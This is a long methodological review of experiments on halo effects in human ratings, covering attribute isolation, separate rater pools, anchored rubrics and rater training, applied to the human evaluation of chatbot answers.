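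The experiment had no reference scores for the attributes, so it measured agreement, not accuracy. Its texts were also far simpler than most chatbot answers. A worker could check a sentence about a restaurant against a short list of facts, but the rater of the canal answer has to read three paragraphs without such a list. Ratings of informativeness would probably not reach a reliability of .93 under those conditions.

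### Hiding what a rater does not need

The isolated naturalness task also left out the list of facts that workers saw in the joint task. Novikova and colleagues removed it because raters didn't need it to judge naturalness. Workers who can't see the list can't notice that a text has omitted the price, so they can't lower its naturalness score for the omission. The missing list, rather than the focus on one attribute, may therefore explain why naturalness correlated less with the other two scores.

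A third version of the task, in which workers score naturalness alone but with the list on the screen, would separate the two explanations. Comparing it with the joint version would show the effect of isolation, and comparing it with the original isolated version would show the effect of hiding the list. All three versions would need either the same workers or groups randomly drawn from one pool.

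There is some reason to think hiding the list mattered. In a similar way, Nisbett and Wilson's silent films removed most of what made the lecturer seem warm or cold but still showed his looks, and the difference in the ratings of his appearance almost disappeared.

The organisers of the E2E NLG Challenge, the competition that had produced the restaurant texts, later ranked 21 systems with the same arrangement. Workers scored quality with the list of facts in view and naturalness without it, in separate tasks. Of the bottom two systems for quality, one came first for naturalness and the other was among the top four. Both wrote much shorter texts than the human authors did, so they had probably left facts out. The challenge didn't also collect the two scores in a joint task, so the result can't show how much halo the arrangement removed. But a developer can learn two quite different things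 about one system from scores collected this way. If the naturalness raters had seen the list, some of them might have marked these short, smooth texts down.

How much an evaluator can hide from raters depends on the attribute. Raters can often judge style without seeing the question, so a well-written answer to the wrong question would get full marks for style, as it should. But some kinds of style depend on the question. An explanation of fractions should be written differently for a seven-year-old than for a teacher, and a rater who sees only the answer can't tell which one the user wanted. The evaluator then has to show the question or ask raters to judge a narrower attribute, such as fluency.

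Hiding the writing from people who rate correctness is harder. They have to read the answer's claims, and in the canal answer those claims are part of the prose that could bias them. An evaluator could extract the claims and present them as a bare list, but the list would also make the facts easier to check, so it would do more than isolate correctness from style. RankME hid the facts only from the people who judged the writing, and those who judged the facts still saw the prose. If polish makes false statements seem true, hiding the prose from fact raters is the more important of the two.

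### Experiments that changed only the order

Much older experiments come closer to testing isolation by itself. Raters judged a group of people either person by person, rating all of one person's traits before moving to the next person, or trait by trait, rating everyone on one trait before moving to the next trait. Raters scored every person on every trait in both arrangements, so only the order of the ratings differed.

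Dandage reviews six such studies, only one of which favoured rating trait by trait. Johnson and Vidulich (1956) had some raters judge everyone on one trait per day, while others judged one person per day on all the traits. The first group showed significantly less halo. Johnson and Vidulich concluded that halo comes from the process of judging and not from real correlations between traits.

Johnson and Vidulich's use of separate days complicates their result. Researchers often measure halo by how little one person's scores vary across traits, and Johnson and Vidulich compared the variances of ratings. Suppose a rater is in a bad mood on Tuesday and marks everything one point lower. If he rates courtesy that day, everyone loses a point on that trait, and each person's scores become more uneven. If he instead rates one man on every trait, all of that man's scores drop by a point and the differences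 between them stay the same. Mood changes alone could therefore make the trait-by-trait group appear to have less halo. The separate days may also have actually reduced halo by giving raters time to forget their earlier scores.

The other five studies found about the same amount of halo under both arrangements. Dandage lists them as Taylor and Hastman (1956), Johnson (1963), Blumberg, De Soto and Kuethe (1966), Brown (1968) and Fontaine (1977). Counting five studies against one is crude because a small study can easily miss a modest effect, but a large and dependable effect should have appeared more than once. Taylor and Manson (1951) reported ratings without the usual signs of halo from raters who worked trait by trait. But those raters also had carefully defined scales, and an investigator supervised each of them, so the order may have had no effect.

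These null results may not carry over to model responses. The raters in the 1966 study judged names on seven traits, so they had to draw on impressions they already held, which no arrangement of the form could undo. A chatbot answer is new to the rater, who can reread it to look for something in particular, and that might make isolating attributes more effective. On the other hand, the rater's impression of the answer is fresh during scoring, and each batch renews it.

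Market researchers have tried the same change of order on brands, again with mixed results. Lüttin (2012), in *Halo Effects in Consumer Surveys*, reviews two toothpaste studies from the early 1970s in which consumers showed less halo when they rated all the brands on one attribute before going on to the next. Wu and Petroshius (1987) also varied the order in a study of shops. Lüttin reports that halo in that study was lower for familiar shops, for important attributes and among women, but does not list rating order among the factors that reduced it. Lüttin considers the evidence inconclusive.

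*Methodological Choices in Rating Speech Samples* (O'Brien, 2015) is the closest of these experiments to rating text, though it used speech. In it, 30 native speakers of German and 42 English-speaking learners of German rated recordings of other learners speaking German for accent, fluency and comprehensibility. Listeners either rated each recording on all three attributes after hearing it once, or rated all the recordings on one attribute before starting on the next. Neither the choice of procedure nor the order of the attributes had a significant overall effect on the ratings, though there was some evidence that the choice of procedure affected the two groups of listeners differently.

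This null result deserves more weight than the ones about names because O'Brien's listeners, like people rating a chatbot's answer, judged language they had just taken in. An effect on halo is still possible, since the correlations between ratings can change while the average ratings stay the same. The listener groups also differed, so a protocol tested on linguists may not work the same way with crowd workers.

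An evaluator could also keep joint rating but hide the earlier scores. Lüttin describes two web-survey experiments, from 2001 and 2004, in which answers to related items correlated less when the items were on several screens instead of one. Lüttin's own survey about smartphones also found less halo when each item had its own screen. This change would add little work, since raters would read a chatbot answer once and then score correctness, relevance and style on separate screens. But the items on such survey scales are often designed to measure the same thing, so without a measure of accuracy, it is hard to know whether separate screens helped people discriminate between the items or just made their answers noisier.

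### Assessment centres

Assessment centres offer a related comparison on a larger scale. Employers put candidates through several exercises, such as a mock meeting or a pile of letters to deal with, and assessors score them on dimensions such as leadership and planning. In some centres the assessors score every dimension right after each exercise, while in others they wait until the candidate has finished all the exercises. Woehr and Arthur (2003) compared the two approaches in a meta-analysis.

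When assessors scored after each exercise, ratings of the same dimension correlated .29 on average, and ratings of different dimensions correlated .58. For assessors who waited until the end, the correlations were .43 and .48, so these assessors agreed better about each dimension and distinguished the dimensions more clearly. Ratings of different dimensions still correlated slightly more than ratings of the same dimension, whereas Campbell and Fiske's standards require the opposite.

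These figures come from different centres, which were not randomly assigned to an approach. Centres that waited to score may have differed in other ways, such as who did the scoring. Woehr and Arthur found that different dimensions correlated .40 when the assessors were psychologists and .64 when they were managers, a larger gap than that between the two approaches. Assessors who wait also have more evidence when they score, which could help them even if they think about all the dimensions at once.

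An evaluator could copy the second approach by having raters read twenty of a model's answers and then score the model once for correctness, once for relevance and once for style. That might work well for comparing two models. It would be less useful for finding faults or training a reward model, because individual answers would no longer have their own correctness scores.

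## Experiments that give each attribute its own raters

When the same people rate style in one batch and correctness in another, the impression they formed of the canal answer while rating its style can still affect the correctness score they give it. Separate rater pools prevent this because each rater scores only one attribute.

Even a careful version of joint rating lacks this protection. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, raters first read each response in full without scoring it, to form an overall impression. They then score whether it answered the question, whether it dealt with the user's constraints and whether empathy displaced substance, and are told to focus on one of these at a time. Raters may not discuss scores until all of them have finished. This rule keeps different raters' scores independent, but it can't make one rater's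 three scores independent, because they all follow the same first impression.

To measure the effect of separate rater pools, a researcher has to score the same responses both ways, once with a different pool for each attribute and once with raters who score every attribute. Each attribute also needs at least two raters per response. With only one, the researcher can't calculate inter-rater reliability, and a lower correlation between attributes might only mean noisier scores. Lai and colleagues ran such a comparison on school essays and knew of no earlier study that had measured halo this way.

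### Two thousand essays and six groups of raters

The 2,000 essays all answered one expository prompt for seventh-graders, and raters at the testing company Pearson scored them from 0 to 3. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a single attribute: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group of 40 scored all four attributes, and a sixth gave only an overall score. For every essay, the researchers drew two raters at random from each group and added their scores. In the fifth group, the same two people supplied an essay's scores on all four attributes.

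The first two columns of the table show how strongly different attributes correlated within each design. The third column correlates one attribute scored by the joint group with a different attribute scored by a single-attribute group. Each pair of attributes has two such correlations, and the value shown is their average.

| | Separate raters | Joint raters | One score from each design |
|---|---|---|---|
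| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 | .53 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 | .54 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 | .44 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 | .57 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 | .52 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 | .50 |

Every correlation was higher when the same people gave both scores, and by a similar amount each time (.12 to .17). An impression that adds about the same amount to every score would produce this pattern. Lai and colleagues estimate that halo may account for 16% to 24% of the joint correlations. The joint scores also fail one of Campbell and Fiske's tests, because the two designs' scores for the same attribute correlated less (.61 to .67) than organisation and voice did when the same raters scored both (.75).

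Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random. In the group that scored development, 85% of raters were under 60, compared with 40% in the joint group. Each group also belonged to one of two scoring centres, so differences between groups could in principle be due to differences between centres. The groups did not differ significantly in gender or race, and all of them trained on the same sample essays.

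The third column of the table helps with this problem. Its correlations are close to those in the first column, and the extra correlation appears only where the same two people gave both scores, as we would expect from individual halo. If the joint group had simply been people who saw good essays as good in every way and agreed on which essays those were, their organisation scores would also have correlated unusually strongly with the other group's development scores.

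Adding two raters' scores together dilutes individual halo, so the table understates the halo in a single rater's scores. Under the score model given earlier, individual halo would make up roughly a fifth of the variance in one joint rater's score. This figure is specific to these essays and this rubric. Such estimates can also vary widely with which grades the statistical model includes. Sunkavalli found halo of .00 to .26 among human essay raters when the model included only people's grades, and .36 to .59 among the same raters when it also included language models' grades.

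Separate raters also agreed slightly better. Scores from two people rating the same single attribute correlated between .47 and .55, compared with .39 to .49 for two joint raters, and the correlation was higher for separate raters on all four attributes. Lai and colleagues suggest that it is harder to be consistent when rating several aspects of an essay at once. But separate raters gave exactly the same score only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 54% to 60% for joint raters, and none of the differences was significant. The study also did not compare the 2,000 essays' scores with expert ones, so the higher correlations do not show that separate raters were more accurate.

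### A correlation above 1

Noise lowers the correlations in both designs, but more in the joint design, where scores are less reliable. The correction for attenuation, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, should therefore widen the gap between the designs, and it does so by a large amount.

The reliabilities have to match the scores. Those above describe one rater, while the correlations in the table come from sums of two raters' scores, which are more reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of such a sum is 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the correlation between two single raters. For development and organisation it works out like this:

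| | Separate raters | Joint raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of development, one rater | .50 | .43 |
| Reliability of development, two raters | .67 | .60 |
| Reliability of organisation, one rater | .50 | .48 |
| Reliability of organisation, two raters | .67 | .65 |
| Observed correlation | .56 | .73 |
| Corrected correlation | .84 | 1.17 |

With the right reliabilities, separate raters give a corrected correlation of .84, which is high but possible. Joint raters give 1.17, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Someone who used the one-rater reliabilities by mistake would get 1.12 even for the separate raters and might conclude that the correction was useless here.

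The formula assumes that the errors in one score are unrelated to the errors in the other. Individual halo raised the correlation between the joint raters' scores, but inter-rater reliability counts that halo as noise, so the formula overcorrects. The impossible figure shows that the joint scores share errors.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 2,000 essays it would usually move a correlation like these by only one or two hundredths. Corrected correlations also run higher for joint raters across the six pairs of attributes, from .87 to 1.24 with four above 1, compared with .61 to .96 for separate raters. When one score comes from each design, the correlation between development and organisation falls back to .78 or .87, depending on which design supplies which score. Both values are near the .84 from separate raters.

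The .84 is corrected for noise and excludes individual halo, but it still includes anything that affects both groups of raters in the same way.

### What the separate raters had in common

Lai and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model, which explains the correlations among scores with a small number of unobserved factors. One version had only a factor for each of the four attributes. Another added two "method" factors, one for what the joint scores shared and one for what the separate scores shared. The version with method factors fitted much better, as one would expect if joint raters show halo.

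Surprisingly, the separate raters' scores also required a method factor. Each rater in those four groups had given only one kind of score, so no impression could carry over from one kind to another. Yet their method factor had roughly twice the variance of a typical attribute factor, compared with four to six times for the joint raters. The two method factors correlated .91, so what the separate scores had in common was almost the same as what the joint scores had in common. Lai and colleagues call the finding "somewhat odd" and suggest that it may resemble a known statistical problem, in which several raters' scores for one response are not independent.

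It must be shared halo or true correlation, because different people gave the scores, which rules out individual halo. Perhaps a lively opening raised every group's opinion of an essay, even among people who were meant to look only at spelling. Or perhaps children who organise an essay well also tend to spell well, and every group noticed a real difference between strong and weak writers. The model has no separate factor for general writing ability, so some of that ability could easily have been included in the method factors.

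The method factors seem to have absorbed a good deal of true correlation along with any halo. After accounting for them, the correlation between development and conventions was −.11, which would mean that seventh-graders who develop their ideas well are slightly worse than others at spelling and grammar. That is hard to believe, and the corrected correlation from separate raters is .61.

Another result looks more like shared halo. When Lai and colleagues analysed only the separate scores and the overall scores, organisation and voice correlated .99 after allowing for noise. Eighty different people had applied two different rubrics and, noise aside, ranked the essays almost identically. Thorndike would probably have called .99 too high, since an essay can have a distinctive voice and badly organised paragraphs. But the descriptions of the two attributes may also overlap, and when children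 of very mixed ability write the essays, the difference between good and bad writers may hide finer distinctions. Training could also have contributed, because all the groups learned from the same sample essays. If one weak essay served as the example of a low score for every attribute, raters may have learned to expect the faults together.

The analysis gave little support for four distinct attributes. One measure of fit favoured a model with four attributes, but another gave nearly equal support to models with one general quality and with two. Lai and colleagues concluded that there were at most two, conventions and everything else, and even these correlated at .85. The journal version, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2015), reaches the same conclusion. On this evidence, an evaluator who hired one group to rate organisation and another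 to rate voice would get the same information from both.

Organisation was the attribute most closely tied to both the joint raters' method factor and the separate raters' method factor, possibly because it best reflects an essay's general quality. The joint raters' factor was least closely tied to conventions. The joint raters' results might also mean that their impression of an essay's organisation influenced their other scores. Lai and colleagues point out that scoring order could explain these results too, since they trained the joint raters to score development and organisation first but did not record the order the raters actually used. The general-quality explanation fits better because it also accounts for the separate raters' results, and those raters had no other scores to influence.

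Planting a defect would separate shared halo from true correlation better than further modelling would. A researcher could shuffle the paragraphs of some essays without changing any sentences, then send the originals and the shuffled copies to raters who score only spelling and grammar. Both versions should get the same scores. If the shuffled copies score lower, the poor organisation has influenced raters who were never asked to score it.

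Separate rater pools should remove individual halo from the correlations for chatbot answers as well as essays, because joint raters of either kind form an impression of the text and score several attributes from it. It is harder to predict how distinct the attributes of chatbot answers will be. Everything the essay raters scored was visible on the page, and the most distinct attribute, conventions, was the one with the firmest rules. Correctness might be even more distinct if raters have a source to check. Without one, they would have to go by how the answer reads, and their scores could correlate with style scores as strongly as organisation scores did with voice scores.

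### Dividing the work in assessment centres

*Impact of common rater variance on construct validity* (Kolk, Born and Van der Flier, 2002) tested separate raters in assessment centres in two studies (N = 200 and N = 52). In the first, some assessors scored a candidate on every dimension of an exercise, while others scored each candidate on only one dimension in one exercise. Correlations between different dimensions of the same exercise were lower with separate assessors, but still higher than correlations between the same dimension in different exercises, so the dimensions remained hard to tell apart.

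The assessors who rated one dimension also had an easier job, so they might have judged better. The second study addressed this. Drollinger (2007), in *Impact of Interrater Reliability on the Construct Validity of Assessment Centers*, describes how every assessor scored all the dimensions of an exercise, and Kolk and colleagues then created the separate condition from the data by taking each dimension's score from a different, randomly chosen assessor. The correlations fell again. Nobody in this study had judged a dimension in isolation, so the drop came from comparing different assessors' scores and not from better judgement.

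If three raters have each scored every chatbot answer on correctness, relevance and style, an evaluator can do the same without collecting new ratings, by taking each attribute's scores from a different rater. The correlations between attributes will then contain no halo from individual raters, though the scores will be no more accurate. Separate pools can improve on this only if people judge an attribute better when it is the only one they score. The modest gain in reliability among the essay raters is some evidence that they do.

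Drollinger raises a different objection to the second study. The joint condition averaged three assessors' scores, while the separate condition used one assessor per dimension. A single assessor's score contains more noise, which lowers correlations whether or not there is any halo. This is a fair point, but noise should also have lowered the correlations between the same dimension in different exercises, and Kolk and colleagues found no difference there. Those correlations were already low, though, so a small drop would have been easy to miss. The essay study doesn't have this weakness, because it used two raters per score in both designs. Its separate scores were also more reliable, and their lower noise would have raised their correlations.

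Drollinger tested the objection on 217 police officers who were candidates for promotion, comparing the average of three assessors with one randomly chosen assessor per dimension. The difference was not significant. All nine correlations within exercises fell, from .78 to .69 on average, but noise alone would be expected to cause some drop. The assessors in this centre had also compared their scores after each exercise and revised any that were more than one point apart. These discussions had removed much of what was individual in their impressions before Drollinger picked different assessors for different dimensions. The study therefore provides little evidence about raters who work alone. It does suggest that discussion before scores are final can defeat the purpose of separate pools, because the correctness and style raters may pass their impressions on to each other.

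Schneider (1990), in *Understanding Assessment Center Dimension and Exercise Constructs*, built an assessment centre for 89 high-school students that included nearly every improvement earlier researchers had recommended. It used only three dimensions: problem solving, interpersonal skills and initiative. Assessors had training in avoiding halo, checklists of typical behaviour, videotapes they could watch in a quiet room, and frequent breaks. Two assessors independently scored each student in each exercise. With few exceptions, a student had different assessors in every exercise, so that an assessor's opinion from one exercise could not influence the scores in the next.

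None of this helped much. Ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise correlated .72 on average. Ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated .25, barely more than the .22 for different dimensions in different exercises, so a student's initiative rating in one exercise predicted their initiative rating in another hardly better than it predicted their problem-solving rating there.

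This result doesn't show that separate rater pools fail, because Schneider divided the assessors by exercise. Within an exercise, the same two people still scored all three dimensions, so individual halo could still affect the scores. Sending each chatbot answer to a different rater, who scores it on every attribute, divides the work in the same way. It spreads the work and stops a rater's opinion of one answer from affecting the next, but it can't reduce the correlation that arises within an answer. To reduce that correlation, different people have to score the correctness and style of the same answer.

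Some of the .72 may also reflect how candidates actually performed rather than halo. A student who is at ease in a role play may well solve problems, get on with people and take the lead there, but do none of these in a group discussion. In *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, Dewberry (2024) draws on later studies that separate the sources of variance in such ratings, and argues that it is now beyond reasonable doubt that the centres fail to measure stable competencies. If a candidate's performance hardly differs across dimensions within an exercise, no assignment of assessors could make the dimensions look distinct. Assessment centres are therefore a harsher test for separate raters than chatbot answers, which can plainly be well written and wrong.

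### What separate pools cannot do

The most serious limit of this design is shared halo. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, note that raters who each score a single attribute may still respond to the same features of a performance, and that the design is harder and more expensive to run.

Eckes and Jin instead try to detect halo in ordinary joint ratings with a statistical model. Good scores are harder to get on some attributes than on others. A normal rater's scores reflect those differences, while a rater with halo scores every attribute as if it were equally hard. The model estimates which kind each rater is. In one dataset from writing tests of German as a foreign language, it flagged three of 12 raters as possible cases of halo, but it fitted the data no better than a model without halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* had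 treated true correlation and halo as impossible to separate, but Eckes and Jin believe that this is no longer true in general.

Their method costs less than separate pools, but it doesn't solve the same problem. It sorts raters into two types, whereas Murphy and Anhalt found that a rater's halo changes a good deal with the material. It also works only if some raters behave differently from others. If everyone's impression flattened the scores in the same way, the attributes would look equally hard, and the model would count the similar scores as true correlation. The method therefore misses halo that all raters share, as separate pools do.

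Separate pools also make it harder to compare the attributes of one response. Suppose the correctness pool is strict and the style pool is generous. A model may then score 3 for correctness and 4 for style even if it is equally good at both, and a developer would wrongly prioritize correctness. In joint rating, the same person scores both attributes, so much of that person's strictness cancels out. Comparing two models on the same attribute is safer, as long as the same pool rates both.

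Finally, separate pools can't show how one person weighs attributes against each other. Suppose half of a chatbot's users care only about correctness and the other half only about style. On average, overall scores would depend equally on both, just as they would if every user cared about both equally. If joint raters score many answers, a researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing each person's overall scores with that person's own scores for correctness and style. With separate pools, the people who give overall scores don't rate correctness or style. A researcher could use the other pools' scores instead, if each overall rater has scored enough answers, but would then be explaining one person's preferences by other people's idea of good style.

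Joint ratings don't settle this question either, because a person who likes an answer may raise its style score to match, making style seem to matter more to the overall score than it did. An evaluator who wants to know both how good the answers are and what individual users value could collect separate scores for all the answers and joint scores for a random sample. Applying Lai and colleagues' comparison to the sample would also show how much individual halo the joint raters have.

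## Anchored rubrics and rater training: experiments with reference scores

Raters who score only one attribute still need a firm standard for what each score means, such as a 3 for correctness. Without one, a fluent answer can raise the scores for every attribute. Anchored rubrics and frame-of-reference training are meant to supply that standard. Most of the evidence on them comes from ratings of job performance and school essays. Much of it includes reference scores, which the isolation experiments lacked, so researchers could check whether ratings became more accurate as well as whether the attributes correlated less.

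### How to build an anchored scale

Smith and Kendall published the classic method in 1963, for rating people at work. To apply it to the correctness of chatbot answers, an evaluator would first ask people who have read many such answers to list specific things that made an answer better or worse. Their list might include "gives the wrong year for the event the user asked about", "gets a minor date wrong" and "explains the facts clearly". The evaluator would then shuffle these examples and give them to a second group, who would use definitions of correctness, relevance and style to sort each example under one attribute. The evaluator would discard any example that people sorted differently. This would probably include "explains the facts clearly", because some people would put it under correctness and others under style.

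Judges then place each remaining example on the scale. Suppose five judges score the example with the wrong year 2, 2, 2, 1 and 2. They nearly agree, so it can serve as the anchor for a 2. If they score "leaves out why the work took ten years" 1, 5, 3, 4 and 2, they disagree too much for the average of 3 to be meaningful, and the evaluator drops the example.

The sorting step matters most for halo, because an anchor that fits two attributes makes their scores correlate even if the rater judges perfectly. The scales that Pulakos used for rating managers had this flaw. A manager who was "inappropriately blunt" deserved a low score for rapport, but the definition of resolving conflict also counted "discussing problems too bluntly" against them, so one blunt remark could lower both scores without any halo.

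A correctness scale for the question about the Suez Canal might look like this:

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every claim that a reader could check is true. | Gives 1869, and all the background is right. |
| 4 | The fact the user asked for is right, but a minor detail is wrong. | Gives 1869, but puts the opening in October instead of November. |
| 3 | The fact the user asked for is right, but a major background claim is wrong. | Gives 1869, but says that a British company dug the canal. |
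| 2 | The fact the user asked for is wrong, but the background is right. | Gives 1859, and the rest is right. |
| 1 | The fact the user asked for is wrong, and so is a major background claim. | Gives 1859, and says that a British company dug the canal. |

None of the anchors mentions clarity, tone, confidence or length, so a rater who admires the prose has no basis on the scale for raising the score. The scale still has gaps. An answer with the right year and five wrong minor details fits neither the 4 nor the 3, and an answer that never gives a year fits none of the anchors. The evaluator has to decide whether leaving out the year counts against correctness or relevance, and tell the raters.

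### Comparisons of scale formats

In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another in their first year. The researchers compared scales built by Smith and Kendall's method and anchored with examples, scales for the same attributes without the anchors, and scales for attributes the researchers had chosen in advance. One kind of halo, which they called composite halo, appeared in all three formats, but they found no evidence of two other kinds in any of them. There was some sign that the attributes derived by Smith and Kendall's method made ratings less lenient and more responsive to differences between the professors. Only one of the two formats with those attributes had anchors, so the way the attributes were chosen may have helped more than the anchors.

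Three professors is a small sample, and the students were rating months of teaching from memory. But anchors did little better in larger comparisons. Borman's 1979 *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* tested five formats on 123 students, who rated videotaped performances in two jobs. Format affected both halo and accuracy, but its effect on accuracy depended on the job, and no format was consistently best. Reviewers became so discouraged that in 1980 Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on research into scale formats.

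Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, argue that this verdict rested on the wrong measure. Most earlier studies compared formats by how much halo or leniency the ratings showed, on the assumption that less meant more accurate ratings. Some studies that measured accuracy found that format did help.

Hoffman and colleagues tried a simpler kind of anchor. Their form defines each attribute and gives examples of good and bad performance, but does not tie the examples to scores. This avoids a familiar problem with Smith and Kendall's scales, where the same person may fit two anchors or none. In a laboratory test, they randomly assigned 151 students to three groups and had them all rate two videotaped managers. One group used a standard form, another used the form with examples, and the third used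 the standard form after 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training.

Both the examples and the training made ratings more accurate than the standard form, by about the same amount overall. On differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater can tell who is good at what, the average error was .24 with the standard form, .21 after training and .20 with the examples. Training was better than the examples at getting the general level of the scores right. A few printed lines were therefore nearly as effective as a training session, but a trainer had also read them aloud, whereas crowd workers would only read them on a screen.

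The same researchers report a field study whose results are weaker than they look. Colleagues of 131 managers filled in an old form without examples, and colleagues of 190 later managers filled in a new form with them. On the seven attributes common to both forms, the average correlation between attributes fell from .58 to .40, after allowing for measurement error. But that average uses absolute values, and several correlations on the old form were negative, such as −.41 between participative leadership and interpersonal sensitivity. With the signs kept, the average rises from .28 to .36. Some very high correlations did fall, such as the one between participative leadership and conflict management, which went from .99 to .54, so people may have told those attributes apart better. However, the managers came from different years, the rest of the form had changed too, and the study had no reference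 scores.

Raters can still show a good deal of halo even when a rubric describes each level in detail. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) planted errors in four essays by school pupils learning English, making one version of each with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and another with seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each read one version of every essay and scored it on seven attributes, each with four carefully described levels. The extra errors should have lowered only the score for spelling and punctuation.

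They lowered five of the other six. The average score for grammar fell from 2.82 to 2.24, for vocabulary from 2.74 to 2.31 and for support of arguments from 2.84 to 2.64. Some of the drop in grammar and vocabulary may be fair, since a misspelt word can look like a grammatical slip or the wrong word, but the arguments were the same in both versions. The sixth attribute, which covered the introduction and conclusion, was the exception, perhaps because raters could judge it from two short passages. Because the averages moved, raters must have shared much of this halo. The level descriptions did not prevent it. They may have reduced it, but the experiment had no group without them for comparison.

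### How frame-of-reference training works

Raters can be given a good scale and still use their own standards. Pulakos thought anchored scales had disappointed for this reason, because people who had not helped write a scale had little incentive to give up their own way of telling good work from bad. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of the raters, who were search-dog handlers. The researchers suggest letting raters see and discuss examples of each level.

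Frame-of-reference training does this. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, pooled four studies that followed the same procedure between 2007 and 2012, with 302 trained students and 169 in a control group. (The students in Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory test are among them, so the two sets of results are not independent.) A session had between three and ten students and lasted about 45 minutes:

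1. The trainer said that they would rate managers on separate attributes, and handed out the scales.
2. The trainer read the definitions and anchors aloud while the students followed on paper, and described behaviour that would deserve a high or a low score.
3. The students watched a practice video of a manager who was above average on some attributes and below average on others, and rated it.
4. The trainer wrote their ratings on a whiteboard, and the group discussed them.
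5. The trainer gave the target score for each attribute and explained why the manager deserved it.

The control group heard the definitions too, but then watched a general film about assessing performance.

The practice answer has to be strong on some attributes and weak on others, because a uniformly good one cannot expose halo. If a chatbot answer deserves a 5 for correctness, relevance and style, a rater who likes it and gives three 5s without checking anything gets every score right, and the feedback rewards the habit that the training is supposed to break. The canal answer works better because its targets are 2, 5 and 5. The same rater would score correctness three points too high, and the trainer could point to the wrong year. A second practice answer should have the opposite strengths, such as a clumsy answer that gives the correct year, 1869. Otherwise raters may learn that correctness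 always gets the low score, or come to distrust good writing.

### Effects on accuracy

Reviewers express the effect of training as *d*, the difference between the trained and untrained averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by *d* = 0.83. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found *d* = 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the older estimate and 69% by the newer one.

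The newer estimate is safer to plan with because it draws on far more studies. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) compare the two figures in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* and note that the difference may also come from how the studies measured accuracy. Roch and colleagues found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was on a measure devised by Borman, the correlation between a person's ratings and the reference scores.

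Both figures describe accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt treated halo as a separate outcome, which makes sense because training can improve accuracy without reducing the correlations between attributes.

### Warning raters about halo

Before frame-of-reference training became popular, the usual method was *error training*, which teaches raters to recognise and avoid halo, leniency and similar mistakes. Pulakos compared the two. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27. One group had error training, one had "accuracy training" (essentially frame-of-reference training), one had a shortened mixture of both, and one had no training. Each kind of training took an hour and a half and used the same two practice videotapes. Discussion of the students' practice ratings covered mistakes such as halo in error training, and how close the ratings were to the right scores in accuracy training.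 All four groups then rated six more videotaped managers on five attributes.

The tapes had unusually good reference scores. Borman, who had made them for earlier research, planned a profile of strengths and weaknesses for each manager, and actors performed scripts that matched it. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and rated the performances, and their average ratings became the reference scores. These agreed closely with the planned profiles (median correlation .93). On one of the eight tapes, the manager had a reference score of 5.93 out of 7 for rapport but 2.77 for structuring the interview, so a rater who relied on a general impression would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

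| | No training | Error training | Accuracy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the reference scores | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with the reference scores | .68 | .77 | .84 | .77 |
| Excess correlation between attributes | .50 | .05 | .40 | .11 |

The last row shows, on a transformed scale, how far the correlations between a rater's attribute scores exceeded the true correlations. The second row converts the transformed values in the thesis back to ordinary correlations. Error training removed almost all of the excess, but those raters' scores were 1.22 points from the reference scores on average, not significantly closer than with no training. Accuracy training left most of the excess but produced the most accurate scores.

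Raters can make attributes correlate less by spreading out their scores, whether or not the differences are real. Suppose a rater wants to give the canal answer a 4 on every attribute. Those scores would differ from the targets of 2, 5 and 5 by an average of 1.33. If the rater remembers the warning about halo and enters 5, 3 and 4 instead, the scores look more independent, but the average difference rises to 2. Several students who had both kinds of training told Pulakos that they had purposely spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate a manager more evenly.

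This may explain why the combination did worse than accuracy training alone. The difference was significant for the correlation with the reference scores but not for the distance from them. Another explanation, from Pulakos, is that the combined group had to take in twice as much in the same time. Error training alone did better than no training on correlation but not on distance, though the error-trained students had practised on two tapes, unlike the untrained group.

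Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found no harm in the combination. In tests with 85 students and then 42 employees, they compared a programme that included error training, frame-of-reference training and practice in observation with narrower programmes and with no training. Among the employees, the average distance from the experts' score for task performance fell from 0.7 to 0.4 after the full programme and to 0.2 a month later. Without training, it fell from 1.1 to 0.9 and stayed there. The programmes lasted from two to thirteen hours, so trainers could add one subject without cutting another. But people joined groups according to when they were free, and the measure was a single average over all the tasks, so a rater with strong halo could do well on it by getting the general level right.

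A narrower warning may be safer. In a follow-up to the spelling experiment, Jansen and colleagues randomly split 66 trainee teachers into two groups. One group read a single sentence saying that research shows spelling errors strongly influence how teachers assess text quality. The other read a request to judge in a balanced and fair way. The specific warning reduced the effect of the planted errors on scores for support of arguments (*d* = 0.80), vocabulary (0.48) and overall task completion (0.46). It had no significant effect on scores for the other three attributes that spelling should not have influenced.

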